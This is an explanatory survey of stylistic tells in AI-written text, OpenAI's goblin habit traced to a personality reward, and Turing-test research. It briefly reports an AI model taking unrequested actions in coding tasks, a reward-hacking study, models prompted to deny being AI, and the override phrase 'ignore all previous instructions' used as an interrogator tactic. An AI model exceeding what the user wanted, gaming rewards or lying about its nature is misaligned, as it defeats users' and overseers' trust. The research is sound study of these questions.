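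Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Graphite's update to *AI Tells* (2026), published on 1 October, found that Opus 5.5 used em dashes 99% less often than Opus 5. By then the newest models tested from all three companies used far fewer of them than people did before ChatGPT, so a text full of em dashes pointed to a person or an older model.

### "Not X but Y"

Another habit, which outlasted the em dash, is to reject one description and put forward another, usually grander one, as in "this is not a phone, it is a companion". Models often joined the two halves with an em dash, but Goedecke points out that a comma works just as well, so removing the dash leaves the pattern intact.

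*Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) identifies the construction with epanorthosis, a figure of classical rhetoric in which speakers correct what they have just said, often to make it stronger. In a speech against Catiline, Cicero said that the man was still alive, then corrected himself by saying that Catiline was even coming to the Senate.

Boggia had three sizes of Claude write short texts in several genres and compared them with human texts. He counted three forms of the pattern: "not X but Y", "not only X but Y", and the same contrast split over two sentences. The results, per 10,000 words, were:

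| Genre | Human | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches | 14.9 | 33.5 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Encyclopedia articles | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Informal answers to questions | 8.2 | 1.3 |

Claude used the pattern about twice as often as people in speeches and about a sixth as often in informal answers. Only these two differences were statistically significant by the usual standard, and neither would remain significant after a strict correction for testing seven genres at once. The human speeches and arguments are mostly from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The arguments come from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, which also uses the pattern, so its presence doesn't prove that a machine wrote a text.

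The counts may understate the gap between machine and human text. When people checked a similar detector for Italian, 82% of the cases it found in machine text were real corrections, compared with 17% in human text, where most were ordinary uses of "but". If the English version makes similar errors, the true human rates are much lower than those in the table.

Studies of newer models found a clearer excess in ordinary articles. The Economist's comparison of 1.2 million words found that ChatGPT and Claude used "not X but Y", "not only but also" and groups of three more often than human writers did. Druck found that GPT-6 Astra used corrective phrases such as "rather than" and "not just" 12 times as often as people. After Opus 5.5 had almost stopped using dashes, it still wrote "rather than simply" at 32 times the human rate and "not only about" at 13 times. These studies counted different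 phrases, so their figures can't be compared to show a trend, but they all show that models kept using these sentence patterns after they cut back on dashes.

The pattern has also spread into public text. Bestvater and colleagues found that "it's not just X, it's Y" and similar sentences on the web rose from 0.9 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to a peak of 2.7 in late 2025, then fell slightly to 2.4 in 2026. Even at the peak, they appeared only about once every 3,700 words. Liebergall (2026) reports in *Your shareholder letter sounds like ChatGPT wrote it* that Barron's found "it's not X, it's Y" in 208 corporate documents in 2025.

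Developers could probably suppress the pattern. When Boggia added one line to his Italian prompts telling Claude to write affirmatively and avoid such corrections, the rate fell by 72% in speeches and 70% in arguments, to roughly the human level. Further training can lower the rate much more. Boggia trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 797 plainly worded answers, and its rate fell from 75.4 per 10,000 words to 1.7. But training it to prefer plain answers over emphatic ones, with a smaller set of 570 pairs, raised the rate slightly, from 60.3 to 68.9.

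The contrast pattern probably persists partly because it can take many forms. An em dash is a single character, which a developer can easily count and penalise, but a model that learns to avoid "it's not X, it's Y" can still write "rather than" or "more than just". Contrasts are also often useful. An argument sometimes has to reject a mistaken view before giving a better one, and a model that never did so would be worse at arguing. Boggia therefore recommends matching the human rate for each genre instead of aiming for zero.

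### Thousands of smaller tells

Graphite's study also looked for tells that nobody had complained about. The researchers took 10,000 human articles written before ChatGPT and had nine models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families each write an article on every topic, for 90,000 in all. They then searched for words, two- and three-word phrases, and "frames" (phrases with gaps in them). They called an expression a tell if it was reasonably common and a model used it at least twice as often as the human writers did.

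Researchers found nearly 13,000 tells across three model families. Claude Opus 5 used "less like a _ and more like" about 105 times as often as people did. Gemini used intensifiers such as "absolutely" and "highly" at 13 times the human rate, and it also favoured formal transitions such as "furthermore". Of all the tells, 65% were specific to a single family.

The tells also changed quickly from one version to the next. GPT-5.6 Sol used "in addition" 14 times as often as its successor, Astra, while Astra used "need not" 17 times as often as Sol. Astra had about 3,700 tells, slightly more than Sol. Of all the tells found in either model, 45% were common to both. Because the two lists were about the same length, this means that roughly six in ten of Sol's tells were still present in Astra.

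The October update found 2,548 tells in Opus 5.5, only 4% fewer than in Opus 5. Opus 5.5 used "can help you" eight times as often as Opus 5 and "is genuinely" one twenty-sixth as often. It also used "this matters" at 116 times the human rate.

Comparing articles on the same topics is a strength of this design, because a difference in subject can't explain a difference in vocabulary. But the human articles are all several years older than the machine ones, and English has changed since 2022, partly because people have picked up expressions from chatbots. Some of the 13,000 may now be much more common in human writing than in the baseline.

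### One AI style or many?

If most tells are specific to a model family, AI writing may not be a single style. Rudnicka and Juzek argue that each model has something like an idiolect, the linguist's term for one person's habits of speech. They tested this idea in their comparison of models from 2024 and 2026, cited earlier for its finding that safety disclaimers faded at OpenAI and grew at Anthropic.

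One study measured how often twelve models used the 150 most frequent words in texts about health misinformation. It then used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to identify the main ways in which the texts differed. The most important one accounted for 37.6% of the variation and separated the models almost perfectly by generation. All six models in the 2024 group fell on one side, and five of the six in the 2026 group fell on the other. The exception, Mistral Nemo, dates from mid-2024, so it fits the pattern too.

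The older models used formal words such as "individuals", "significant" and "promoting" more often, while the newer ones used more of "because", "truth", "real", "not" and "but". That would fit the rise of corrective phrasing, although a writer has more reason than usual to point out false claims in an essay on misinformation.

Models of the same generation still differed widely. Claude Haiku 4.5 used about 30,600 contractions such as "don't" and "it's" per million words, while GPT-5.4 Mini used about 1,200 and Gemini 3 Flash about 1,600. Most of Gemini's were negatives like "don't", whereas most other models used forms like "it's" more often. These habits seem stable. When Rudnicka and Juzek ran an old Mistral model twice more, the analysis placed both sets of text in almost the same position.

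So each generation of models shares a style, and each model adds its own habits. The shared style showed up in very common words, which readers hardly notice, while the family-specific tells Graphite found are mostly longer, rarer expressions. Rudnicka and Juzek used mainly small models, so larger ones might group differently, and their word and contraction results come from a single topic. But the same pattern appeared in Lee's Korean abstracts, where an American and a Korean model from 2024 overused the same words.

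This also affects how useful a new tell is. Recognising Claude's "less like a _ and more like" does little to help identify text from GPT-6 Astra. Treating contractions as a sign of a human writer works well for GPT-5.4 Mini but badly for Claude Haiku 4.5.

### Are old tells replaced?

Graphite concludes that tells shift between versions but do not go away. In its counts, Astra and Opus 5.5 both had about as many tells as the models before them. But the average strength of 11 famous tells fell by 21% to 50%, depending on the model family, and Astra now uses such expressions 29% less often than human writers. Developers may be removing the habits that people complain about and leaving the rest. The counts don't show whether developers intend this, or whether removing an old tell creates a new one.

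Whether AI writing as a whole is becoming more human depends on the company. The Economist judged that AI prose gets closer to human prose with every update, but Graphite compared overall word frequencies and found this only for Claude. The gap between Opus 5.5 and human writing was 19% smaller than for Opus 5, while the gap for OpenAI's Astra was 8% larger than for Sol. Graphite also had Claude Opus 5 score articles for "mannered" prose, which uses metaphor and flourish where a direct statement would do. Opus 5's articles scored about 2.5 times as high as the human ones, Opus 5.5's about 1.6 times and Astra's 1.2 times. These scores may be biased because Opus 5 is itself a Claude model, though it did rate Astra's writing as plainer than that of both Claude models.

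The number of tells depends heavily on the threshold. A phrase that falls from 2.1 times the human rate to 1.9 times drops off the list, and one that moves the other way counts as new, although no reader could see the difference. Chance alone can cause such changes. If a phrase appears in 250 of 10,000 machine articles and 125 of 10,000 human ones, the ratio is exactly 2, but in a fresh sample of the same size it could easily be anywhere from about 1.6 to 2.5. Some of the apparent turnover between versions, and some of the 65% of tells confined to one family, must come from phrases close to the threshold. A threshold of ten times the human rate would give a much shorter list and show more clearly which changes were real.

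Some habits also appear on the list several times. Opus 5.5's "this matters", "why _ matters" and "matters most" are three entries, but a reader would see them as one mannerism. Human writers have mannerisms too. Rudnicka and Juzek found larger differences between human writers than between models, although the people had not written to the same prompts. If ten thousand articles from one newspaper were compared with everyone else's, many expressions would probably appear at twice the usual rate.

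Readers could not notice most of these tells. If a phrase appears in 1 in 40 machine articles and 1 in 80 human ones, someone counting it would need about 1,800 articles of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. By contrast, GPT-4.1 put about ten em dashes into one 1,000-word essay.

The claim that new tells replace old ones is therefore well supported for software that can add up thousands of small differences, but only partly for human readers. As groups, Astra's corrective phrases and Claude's remarks about what matters are frequent enough for an attentive reader to notice. But none of the newer habits is as easy to check as the em dash, which anyone could find with a word processor's search.

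## The goblin habit in OpenAI's models

Outsiders can usually only guess how a verbal habit got into a model, because companies keep their rewards and training data private. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) is a rare exception. It traces a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to one reward and describes the company's attempts to remove the habit.

The creatures mostly appeared in metaphors. Mother Jones (2026) lists phrases that users reported, including "because ovens are filthy little goblins". People sometimes write like this, but seldom in practical advice, so the word "goblin" was a tell, and it was easy to search for.

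### From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking for specific verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI says the habit may have started earlier, and that the increases didn't look especially alarming at the time.

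That reaction is easier to understand if the word was rare to begin with. OpenAI gives only the relative increase. If "goblin" had appeared in one response in 10,000, a 175% rise would have put it in about one in 3,600, and most users would still never have seen it.

In March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4, and the creatures became more common again. Some users complained that "goblin" came up in "almost every conversation", according to Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us*. OpenAI investigated a second time and found that many of the goblins came from "Nerdy", one of the optional personalities that ChatGPT users could pick. Each personality added a standing instruction to the user's conversations. OpenAI's instruction for Nerdy described a playful, wise mentor who would undercut pretension with playful language. The parts that OpenAI has published don't mention creatures.

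Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so a Nerdy response contained, on average, about 78 times as many goblin mentions as any other response. OpenAI took this as evidence that its models weren't just following an internet fashion, which would have spread the word more evenly across responses. Such a fashion had existed, and "goblin mode" was Oxford's word of the year in 2022. That may help explain why a model asked to be playful would mention goblins in particular, but not why the word became more common with each release.

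The instruction also couldn't explain the remaining third of the mentions, which came from conversations without the Nerdy personality.

### A reward for playfulness

One of the rewards that OpenAI used in reinforcement learning was meant to encourage the Nerdy style. To see whether this reward was responsible for the goblin habit, the company used Codex, its coding agent, to compare a model's attempts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with its attempts at the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward gave higher scores to the attempts that contained either word.

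Comparing attempts at the same task rules out differences in subject matter. It doesn't prove that the words themselves raised the score, because an answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout. A better test would replace "goblin" with a duller word and score the same answer again. OpenAI doesn't report running this test or say how large the difference in scores was.

The habit could develop either way. Training usually scores a whole answer rather than individual words, so it makes everything in a high-scoring answer somewhat more likely, including words that didn't raise the score.

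A small advantage can then build up. Suppose each round of training multiplies the odds that an answer contains the word by a constant k:

odds after n rounds = starting odds × kⁿ

If k is 1.1 and the word starts in one in 1,000 answers, it will appear in about one in 58 after 30 rounds and almost one in four after 60. Real training is much less regular, but this shows how a habit can look negligible at one check and be common by the next.

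Mother Jones attributes the scores to human evaluators, but OpenAI's account mentions only a "reward signal", which could equally have come from another model. If it did, experiments like Juzek and Ward's, which tested whether people prefer words like "delve", would not detect this kind of cause.

### How the goblins spread

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instruction was present, but during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. For example, if the share of Nerdy samples with these mentions rose from 1% to 5%, the share of other samples with them might have risen from 0.02% to 0.1%. The model uses the same parameters in every conversation, so training that makes a word more likely in one setting can easily make it more likely elsewhere.

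OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training. That is the most likely explanation, but a parallel rise could also have a common cause, such as goblins in some other part of the training data. OpenAI doesn't describe a comparison run without the Nerdy reward that would have distinguished between these explanations.

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) did include a comparison of this kind, for a much cruder habit. The experiment trained small models on multiple-choice mathematics in a way that rewarded choosing option A, then gave them 50 questions on subjects where the training had not rewarded that choice, such as biology, logic and management. In one of the clearest cases, versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B with the biased training chose A on roughly 72% to 80% of the questions, compared with 24% to 32% for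 versions without it. The effect didn't appear in every model, and 50 questions is a small test.

The habit can also spread through training data, because developers often reuse a model's answers as examples for later training. When OpenAI searched the examples for GPT-5.5, it found many that contained "goblin" or "gremlin". It also found suspiciously many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. A model that learns from such examples can pick up the habit by imitation, even if training no longer rewards it. If the examples don't include the Nerdy instruction, the model also learns to mention goblins without being asked to be nerdy.

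Researchers have since used the same route to instill the goblin habit on purpose. For *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a study of how trained habits carry over between contexts, they had a small Qwen model answer 10,000 ordinary requests. The model's instructions combined the opening of the Nerdy prompt with an order to always include a goblin. The researchers kept only the answers that included one, as training data for instilling the habit. One answer, to a question about the time in Perth, includes a piece of ancient goblin wisdom.

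OpenAI hasn't said how much of GPT-5.5's habit came from reused answers and how much from the reward, so its account is better evidence that both were present than of how much each contributed.

### Why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. If former Nerdy users then got answers like everyone else's, the retirement alone would have cut goblin mentions by about two thirds. The company's figures show a drop for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version that reasons before answering. But retiring the personality removed only the setting where the habit was strongest.

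OpenAI also addressed the cause by removing the reward that favoured goblins and filtering out training data that contained the creature words. These changes could help only models that had not yet gone through the affected training, and GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 used the words more than GPT-5.4 had, even though the Nerdy personality was never available in GPT-5.5.

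Employees noticed the habit as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex that the model was never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". Willison (2026) quoted the instruction on 28 April. OpenAI could presumably have repeated some of the training instead, but that would have been an expensive way to remove a harmless word.

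Users found this line in Codex's public code before OpenAI had explained it. According to Techflie's *OpenAI really really really wants GPT 5.5 to stop randomly talking* (2026), a repost of a Business Insider article, the line appeared four times. In the same instructions, OpenAI asked for a "vivid inner life", so it was encouraging personality while banning one of its results. It also discouraged em dashes and, as Gizmodo's *Never Talk About Goblins* shows, sentences of the form "I will do X, not Y". OpenAI was evidently using instructions to suppress the better-known tells too.

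The instruction banning these creatures did not remove the habit from the model. OpenAI published a command that let users who wanted the creatures back launch Codex without the ban. The ban also may not have worked reliably. PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI* mentions a user who still saw goblins and gremlins after the update. When another user posted a GPT-5.5 message about a "perf gremlin" (a performance problem), an OpenAI engineer replied, "I thought we fixed this sorry."

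On 5 May, TidBITS's *ChatGPT’s Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI’s Fixes* (2026) described a long conversation about a presentation in which ChatGPT kept bringing up goblins, including the line "The spreadsheet goblin is still a goblin." The title is a little unfair, since the instruction OpenAI had described was for Codex and this conversation was with ChatGPT. The user added "And don't mention goblins!" to his own custom instructions.

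It is unclear whether later models still have the habit. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published goblin counts for GPT-5.6 or the GPT-6 models, which should have benefited from the cleaned-up training. *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* says that OpenAI trained those two models with methods similar to those it used for GPT-6 Astra, so all three could well share any remaining habit. Counting creature words in the models' output at several reasoning settings, with no instruction about creatures, would settle the question.

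OpenAI also kept adjusting its models' style. Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI is making GPT-5.5 Instant 'more fun' to talk to* that a June update was supposed to make the model more enjoyable in conversation. This aim is similar to that of the Nerdy reward, and it could produce other tics if some words happen to score well.

### Who noticed

People drew attention to the habit at every stage. Users complained about GPT-5.1's tone, a safety researcher suggested which words to count, users complained again about GPT-5.4, and employees spotted the problem in GPT-5.5. OpenAI contrasts the habit with bugs that show up as a falling evaluation score or a jump in a training metric. Mentioning goblins doesn't make a correct answer wrong, and nobody had a reason to count the mentions until someone had noticed them.

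Tests can detect a change of this size when their designers know what to look for. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared two ways of predicting how rates of misbehaviour would change between models in the GPT-5 series. Simulating ordinary use correctly predicted the direction of change in 20 of 27 cases, and using deliberately challenging prompts did so in 16. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was right in 12 of 13 cases and the challenging prompts in 7. The rise in "goblin" after GPT-5.1 was well above that threshold, so a similar simulation might have caught it if it had also counted uses of the word. The study tracked categories of harm, such as violent wrongdoing and self-harm.

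OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* describes a less visible tendency that tests did find. In evaluations of misaligned behaviour during coding tasks, GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user wanted, for instance by taking unrequested actions, though this remained rare.

Quick checks by outsiders could miss the goblins even after they were famous. The LessWrong post *goblin mode 24 hours later* describes spending about an hour with OpenAI's models without getting a goblin from basic one-message prompts. All of these tests used high reasoning, which was probably the wrong setting, because Arena had found that the increase in goblins, gremlins and trolls in GPT-5.5's responses was clearest with high reasoning off. The sample may also have been too small. If one response in 500 contained a goblin, 50 prompts would produce none about 90% of the time.

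OpenAI noticed the habit before it could explain it, and about four months passed between its first count and its discovery of the Nerdy connection. To trace the habit to the reward, the company needed records of which personality each user had chosen and how the reward had scored individual attempts. Users could report the goblins, but they couldn't have traced them to the reward without those records.

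The case is good evidence that a reward aimed at one optional style can affect a model's other conversations, and that the resulting habit can outlast the style. It is little evidence of how often this happens. "Goblin" is a rare and funny word, so people remembered it and posted screenshots. A similar increase in "usually" might have gone unnoticed, so the habits that become public are a biased sample of the ones that training creates.

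The goblin habit also can't show that a harmful habit would spread as easily, since developers already test for many kinds of harm and might catch it earlier. But some harmful habits would be harder to trace and remove. OpenAI could search its training data for "goblin", though even then someone had to work out that most mentions of frogs weren't part of the habit. If a model became slightly too willing to agree with its users, there would be no equivalent word to search for.

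## Live conversation in Turing tests

In a live conversation, someone who suspects a machine can ask whatever seems most likely to expose it and then follow up on the answer, while a reader can only wait for a tell to appear, such as a favoured word or a mention of a goblin. Turing tests measure how well people can identify machines by questioning them.

### One witness or two

In a two-party test, an interrogator exchanges messages with one witness and then decides whether it was a person or a program. The witness's score is the share of games in which interrogators call it human. In a three-party test, which is closer to Turing's original game, the interrogator talks to two witnesses at once. The interrogator knows that one is a person and the other a machine, and has to pick the person.

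Random guessing gives a machine 50% in both designs, but a 50% score in the two-party test is weaker evidence that interrogators can't tell the machine from a person, because they also mistake people for machines. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, found that interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and people to be human 67% of the time. Interrogators did no better than chance at identifying GPT-4, but their verdicts still carried some information. They judged GPT-4 to be an AI in 46% of games and people to be an AI in 33%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. An "AI" verdict would therefore raise a 50% prior probability that the other party is a machine to 58%.

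The three-party test removes this ambiguity because the interrogator compares a machine directly with a person and knows that exactly one of them is human. If a machine scores 50%, interrogators judge it to be the human as often as they choose the actual person.

### Scores from 2023 to 2026

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists who began this work at the University of California San Diego, have run the longest series of these tests. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), they analyzed 4,730 two-party games from a public website where 1,979 people played. In 2024 they paid 500 people, recruited through the research site Prolific, to play one two-party game each.

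The three-party tests came next. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports 1,023 games with a five-minute limit, played by 126 students and 158 Prolific workers, who took turns as interrogator and witness. Another 205 Prolific workers played 396 games that lasted 15 minutes.

Each test included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. If interrogators couldn't spot ELIZA, a high score for a newer model would mean little. These are the shares of games in which interrogators took each witness for the human:

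| Witness | 2023, two-party | 2024, two-party | 2026, three-party, 5 minutes | 2026, three-party, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA | 22% | 22% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-3.5 with persona | 20% at best | 50% | | |
| GPT-4 with persona | 49.7% at best | 54% | | |
| GPT-4o, no persona | | | 21% | |
| Llama 3.1 405B, no persona | | | 38% | |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | | | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | | | 36% | |
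| GPT-4.5 with persona | | | 73% | |
| GPT-5 with persona | | | | 59% |
| People | 66% | 67% | | |

The columns can't be read as a record of improving models. GPT-3.5's score rose from at most 20% to 50% within about a year, but the researchers had changed the prompt and the model version, and replaced volunteers, many of whom played repeatedly, with paid newcomers. Even ELIZA's score depends on what interrogators expect of an AI. Some chose it as the human over a real person because it was sarcastic or unhelpful, and one wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude."

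Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time. If they had been unable to tell the witnesses apart, the figure would have been about 50%. They evidently noticed a difference and drew the wrong conclusion from it, so an interrogator who always chose the witness that seemed less human would have been right 73% of the time. The difference had come to indicate the opposite of what they took it to mean, as the em dash did after models cut back on it. Jones and Bergen suggest that the model matched people's idea of a human better than the humans did.

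### What the persona hid

Every language model in the three-party tests received the rules of the game, some recent news and an instruction to convince the interrogator that it was human. In some games the researchers added a persona prompt, which told the model to talk like a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. The persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's odds of winning almost fivefold. Without it, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA.

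So GPT-4.5 still had its ordinary tells in 2025, but a paragraph of instructions hid them. The 36% figure probably overstates how often its default output would pass as human, because even the shorter prompt told the model to try.

In *Judging the Judges* (Rathi, Bergen and Jones, 2025), people read transcripts of two-party Turing tests and judged whether each witness was human. They judged GPT-4o to be human 84% of the time when it was given an informal persona, and 30% of the time when it was given only a minimal prompt.

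The researchers have published the full persona that did best in 2023, an earlier version of the one in the 2024 test. It told GPT-4 to type mostly in lowercase, misspell words, swear occasionally and admit to not knowing much. It also told the model to be "pretty bad at math" and never to write a full sentence where a word or two would do. These instructions address most of the traits that give a chatbot away, including correct spelling, broad knowledge and long answers. In a small comparison, telling the model to make some errors instead of few raised its score from 35% to 50%.

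Software delayed the model's replies to hide its speed. In 2023 the delay was one second, plus 0.3 seconds per character and a small random amount, so a 40-character reply took at least 13 seconds. Interrogators sometimes gave slowness as a reason for thinking a witness was human, about equally often for people and for models.

Short replies also leave less text for a tell to appear in. In the five-minute three-party tests, a typical conversation had eight messages, about four from each side. If a witness writes 60 words, even one who uses em dashes as often as GPT-4.1, at ten per 1,000 words, would produce fewer than one on average.

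In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. A Finnish experiment from May 2026 casts doubt on the second claim. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, described their Turing test to ChatGPT 5.2 and asked it to write the persona prompt. The prompt described a Finnish student or worker aged 18 to 35 who forgets details and is sometimes inconsistent. It also included warnings against lists, textbook structure, overly balanced arguments and "continual friendly validation", which are typical of how chatbots write by default.

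With this prompt, ChatGPT 5.2 was as convincing as the human respondents. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 chose the model and 3 were undecided. With so few judges, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds. The researchers had predicted that judges would do better than chance, because models learn from much less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language. ChatGPT may also have learned what such a prompt should contain from earlier Turing tests, since the 2023 persona had been public for more than two years.

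### What interrogators asked, and what worked

In the five-minute three-party tests, interrogators made small talk about the witness's day or personal details in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%.

The most accurate interrogators typed nonsense or random keys, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to override a model's instructions, such as "ignore all previous instructions". Few people tried either. Asking about the weather or human experiences was among the least effective approaches.

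Two years earlier, in the 2024 test, interrogators who asked about human experiences were right 75% of the time, close to the 78% for those who asked about logic or maths. The two tests had different designs and models, so the tactic may not really have become less effective, but we would expect it to as models get better at imitating the many descriptions of love and grief in their training text.

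All these figures are correlations. People who think of typing nonsense may be better interrogators in general. In 2024, interrogators who accused the witness of being an AI were right 80% of the time, but they had probably made up their minds before accusing it.

Being able to choose questions seems to have helped interrogators surprisingly little. In the live games that Rathi and colleagues used, interrogators were right 64% of the time and people who only read the transcripts were right 60% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. The readers benefited from the interrogators' questions, but an interrogator who used follow-up questions well should still have had a larger advantage.

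Interrogators most often explained their verdicts by style. In 2024, 43% of their reasons concerned features such as spelling, grammar and tone, while only 10% concerned knowledge or reasoning. In the three-party tests, the explanations that accompanied accurate verdicts were about how a witness handled questions, such as always answering with another question, or about the witness not knowing something that any AI would know. Such gaps in knowledge had become a sign that a witness was human, much as arithmetic mistakes did once models could calculate.

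The Finnish test shows how badly a cue can mislead people once models have learned to imitate it. After each pair of answers, judges said which respondent was human and why. In 23 of these assessments, they cited colloquial language as a sign of a person. They were right in 2, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. Random guessing would get 2 or fewer of the 17 decided cases right only about once in 850 tries, but that figure treats the cases as independent, and some judges contributed more than one.

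Segersven and Henttonen scored each approach by subtracting wrong assessments from right ones and dividing by the total, including undecided ones. A score of 0 is chance:

| What the judge relied on | Assessments | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Language and style | 58 | -0.35 |
| Signs of a personal self, such as memories and tastes | 73 | 0.14 |
| Known abilities and limits of language models | 24 | 0.29 |
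| Physical surroundings and senses | 14 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | -0.11 |

The positive score for questions about models' limits is based on only 24 assessments and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The negative score for language is much better supported, and it reverses what sociologists had found in games where people imitated members of other groups. Language was the most accurate cue in those games because outsiders get the local way of speaking slightly wrong. Half of the Finnish judges started with language, presumably because they expected a machine to be bad at slang.

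### "As an AI language model"

Interrogators can also just ask. In 19% of the five-minute three-party games, they asked a witness directly whether it was human.

Most self-descriptions in raw text come from people, so a model trained only on that text could easily claim to be a person. Developers train chatbots to identify themselves as AI, so this tell is deliberate. Its best-known wording, "As an AI language model", often appeared where nobody had asked. Some developers, including OLMo 2's, have since filtered out training examples associated with the phrase.

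Some models still mention being an AI in essays that don't call for it. In the 2026 texts that Rudnicka and Juzek collected, the small open model OLMo 3 7B did so 16% of the time. These mentions were concentrated in a few models and in essays on climate and global warming, so the habit didn't fade evenly.

Developers have reason to keep models identifying themselves as machines when asked. Jones and Bergen note that without any prompt a language model would fail a Turing test for trivial reasons, such as admitting what it is. Researchers therefore have to suppress the admission. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) asked candidate chatbots "Are you a bot?" and rejected any that said yes. They then told the one they chose, GPT-4-Turbo, to deny being a robot in a single sentence. The prompt that ChatGPT 5.2 wrote for the Finnish test included a similar instruction.

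Directly asking a chatbot whether it is an AI therefore works well only if nobody has told it to lie. A developer could train a model to admit to being an AI whatever its instructions, and Claude's constitution includes a rule meant to ensure this when users sincerely ask. But anyone can download Llama 3.1, which passed in the three-party tests, and run it with any prompt.

### Is five minutes too short?

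Temtsin and colleagues think time limits explain why models pass. They ran 37 three-party games with no time limit, each with a new interrogator, and only one interrogator mistook GPT-4-Turbo for the human. The games took about 14 minutes on average. The team also ran 37 games in which a man pretended to be a woman, as Turing had proposed. Interrogators identified the woman in only 16 of these, so the men passed far more often than GPT-4-Turbo did.

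Their own data give little support to the idea that time made the difference. Game length did not predict whether the interrogator was right, and the verdict was correct in every game that ended within five minutes.

The prompt is a more likely cause. It instructed GPT-4-Turbo to answer "in formal language" while frequently making grammatical errors, an odd combination for a student. It also instructed the model to pause before answering, which a language model can't do by itself, so unless the test software added a delay, the replies would have arrived as soon as the model generated them. The interrogators and the human witnesses also came from the same university in New Zealand, so they could ask each other about local matters.

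The 15-minute games are a better test of the time limit, because Jones and Bergen kept the persona and one of the models, Llama, the same. Conversations had a median of 22 messages, nearly three times as many as in the five-minute games. Interrogators still chose Llama as the human in 56% of games, down from 65% among Prolific workers in the shorter games. The drop is about 1.6 times its standard error, so it could be chance or a modest benefit of extra time. GPT-5 scored 59%. Jones and Bergen could not retest GPT-4.5, which had scored 73% in the five-minute games, because OpenAI had withdrawn it.

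The Finnish games had no time limit and took 30 to 100 minutes, but each participant was also answering somebody else's questions, and the typical judge asked only five. The researchers told ChatGPT 5.2 to match the length of the human's answer and showed both answers together, so judges couldn't use length or speed to identify the machine. Jones and Bergen suggest tests lasting an hour or several hours as a next step. In a conversation that long, a model would have to keep the details of an invented life consistent, which existing tests hardly examine.

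Critics also object to the persona. Temtsin and colleagues compare it with Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy and made headlines in 2014 for supposedly passing a Turing test. Judges may excuse poor answers from a bored teenager, as they may from a boy writing in a foreign language. This criticism is fair for the two-party tests but has less force in the three-party version, where a dull or evasive witness competes with a real person who is trying to seem human. The persona still limits what a pass shows, because GPT-4.5 could pass as a young person who says little, but the tests don't show whether it could pass as a talkative historian.

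### Judges who know more

The judges in these tests were ordinary people with no training, and it isn't clear how much training would help. Among the 2023 volunteers, those who knew more about language models were more accurate, and accuracy rose with the number of games played. In the 2024 test and the three-party tests, knowledge of language models made no consistent difference. Jones and Bergen propose recruiting experts in AI or psychology and letting people practise with feedback, but they haven't tried either yet.

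Sharing a community with the human witness may help interrogators more than knowing about AI. The San Diego students did better than the Prolific workers against every model, perhaps because they could ask about campus life or current slang. Even so, they picked GPT-4.5 with its persona as the human over a fellow student 69% of the time. Segersven and Henttonen also describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which the model had the slang and the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

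*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) tested a system built to imitate one of the paper's authors from ten years of personal messages. Twenty friends and colleagues each chatted with the author and the system, and 13 correctly picked the author. Friends ought to be harder to fool than strangers, but with so few rounds, the true rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. They could have been guessing, or they could be quite good at telling the two apart.

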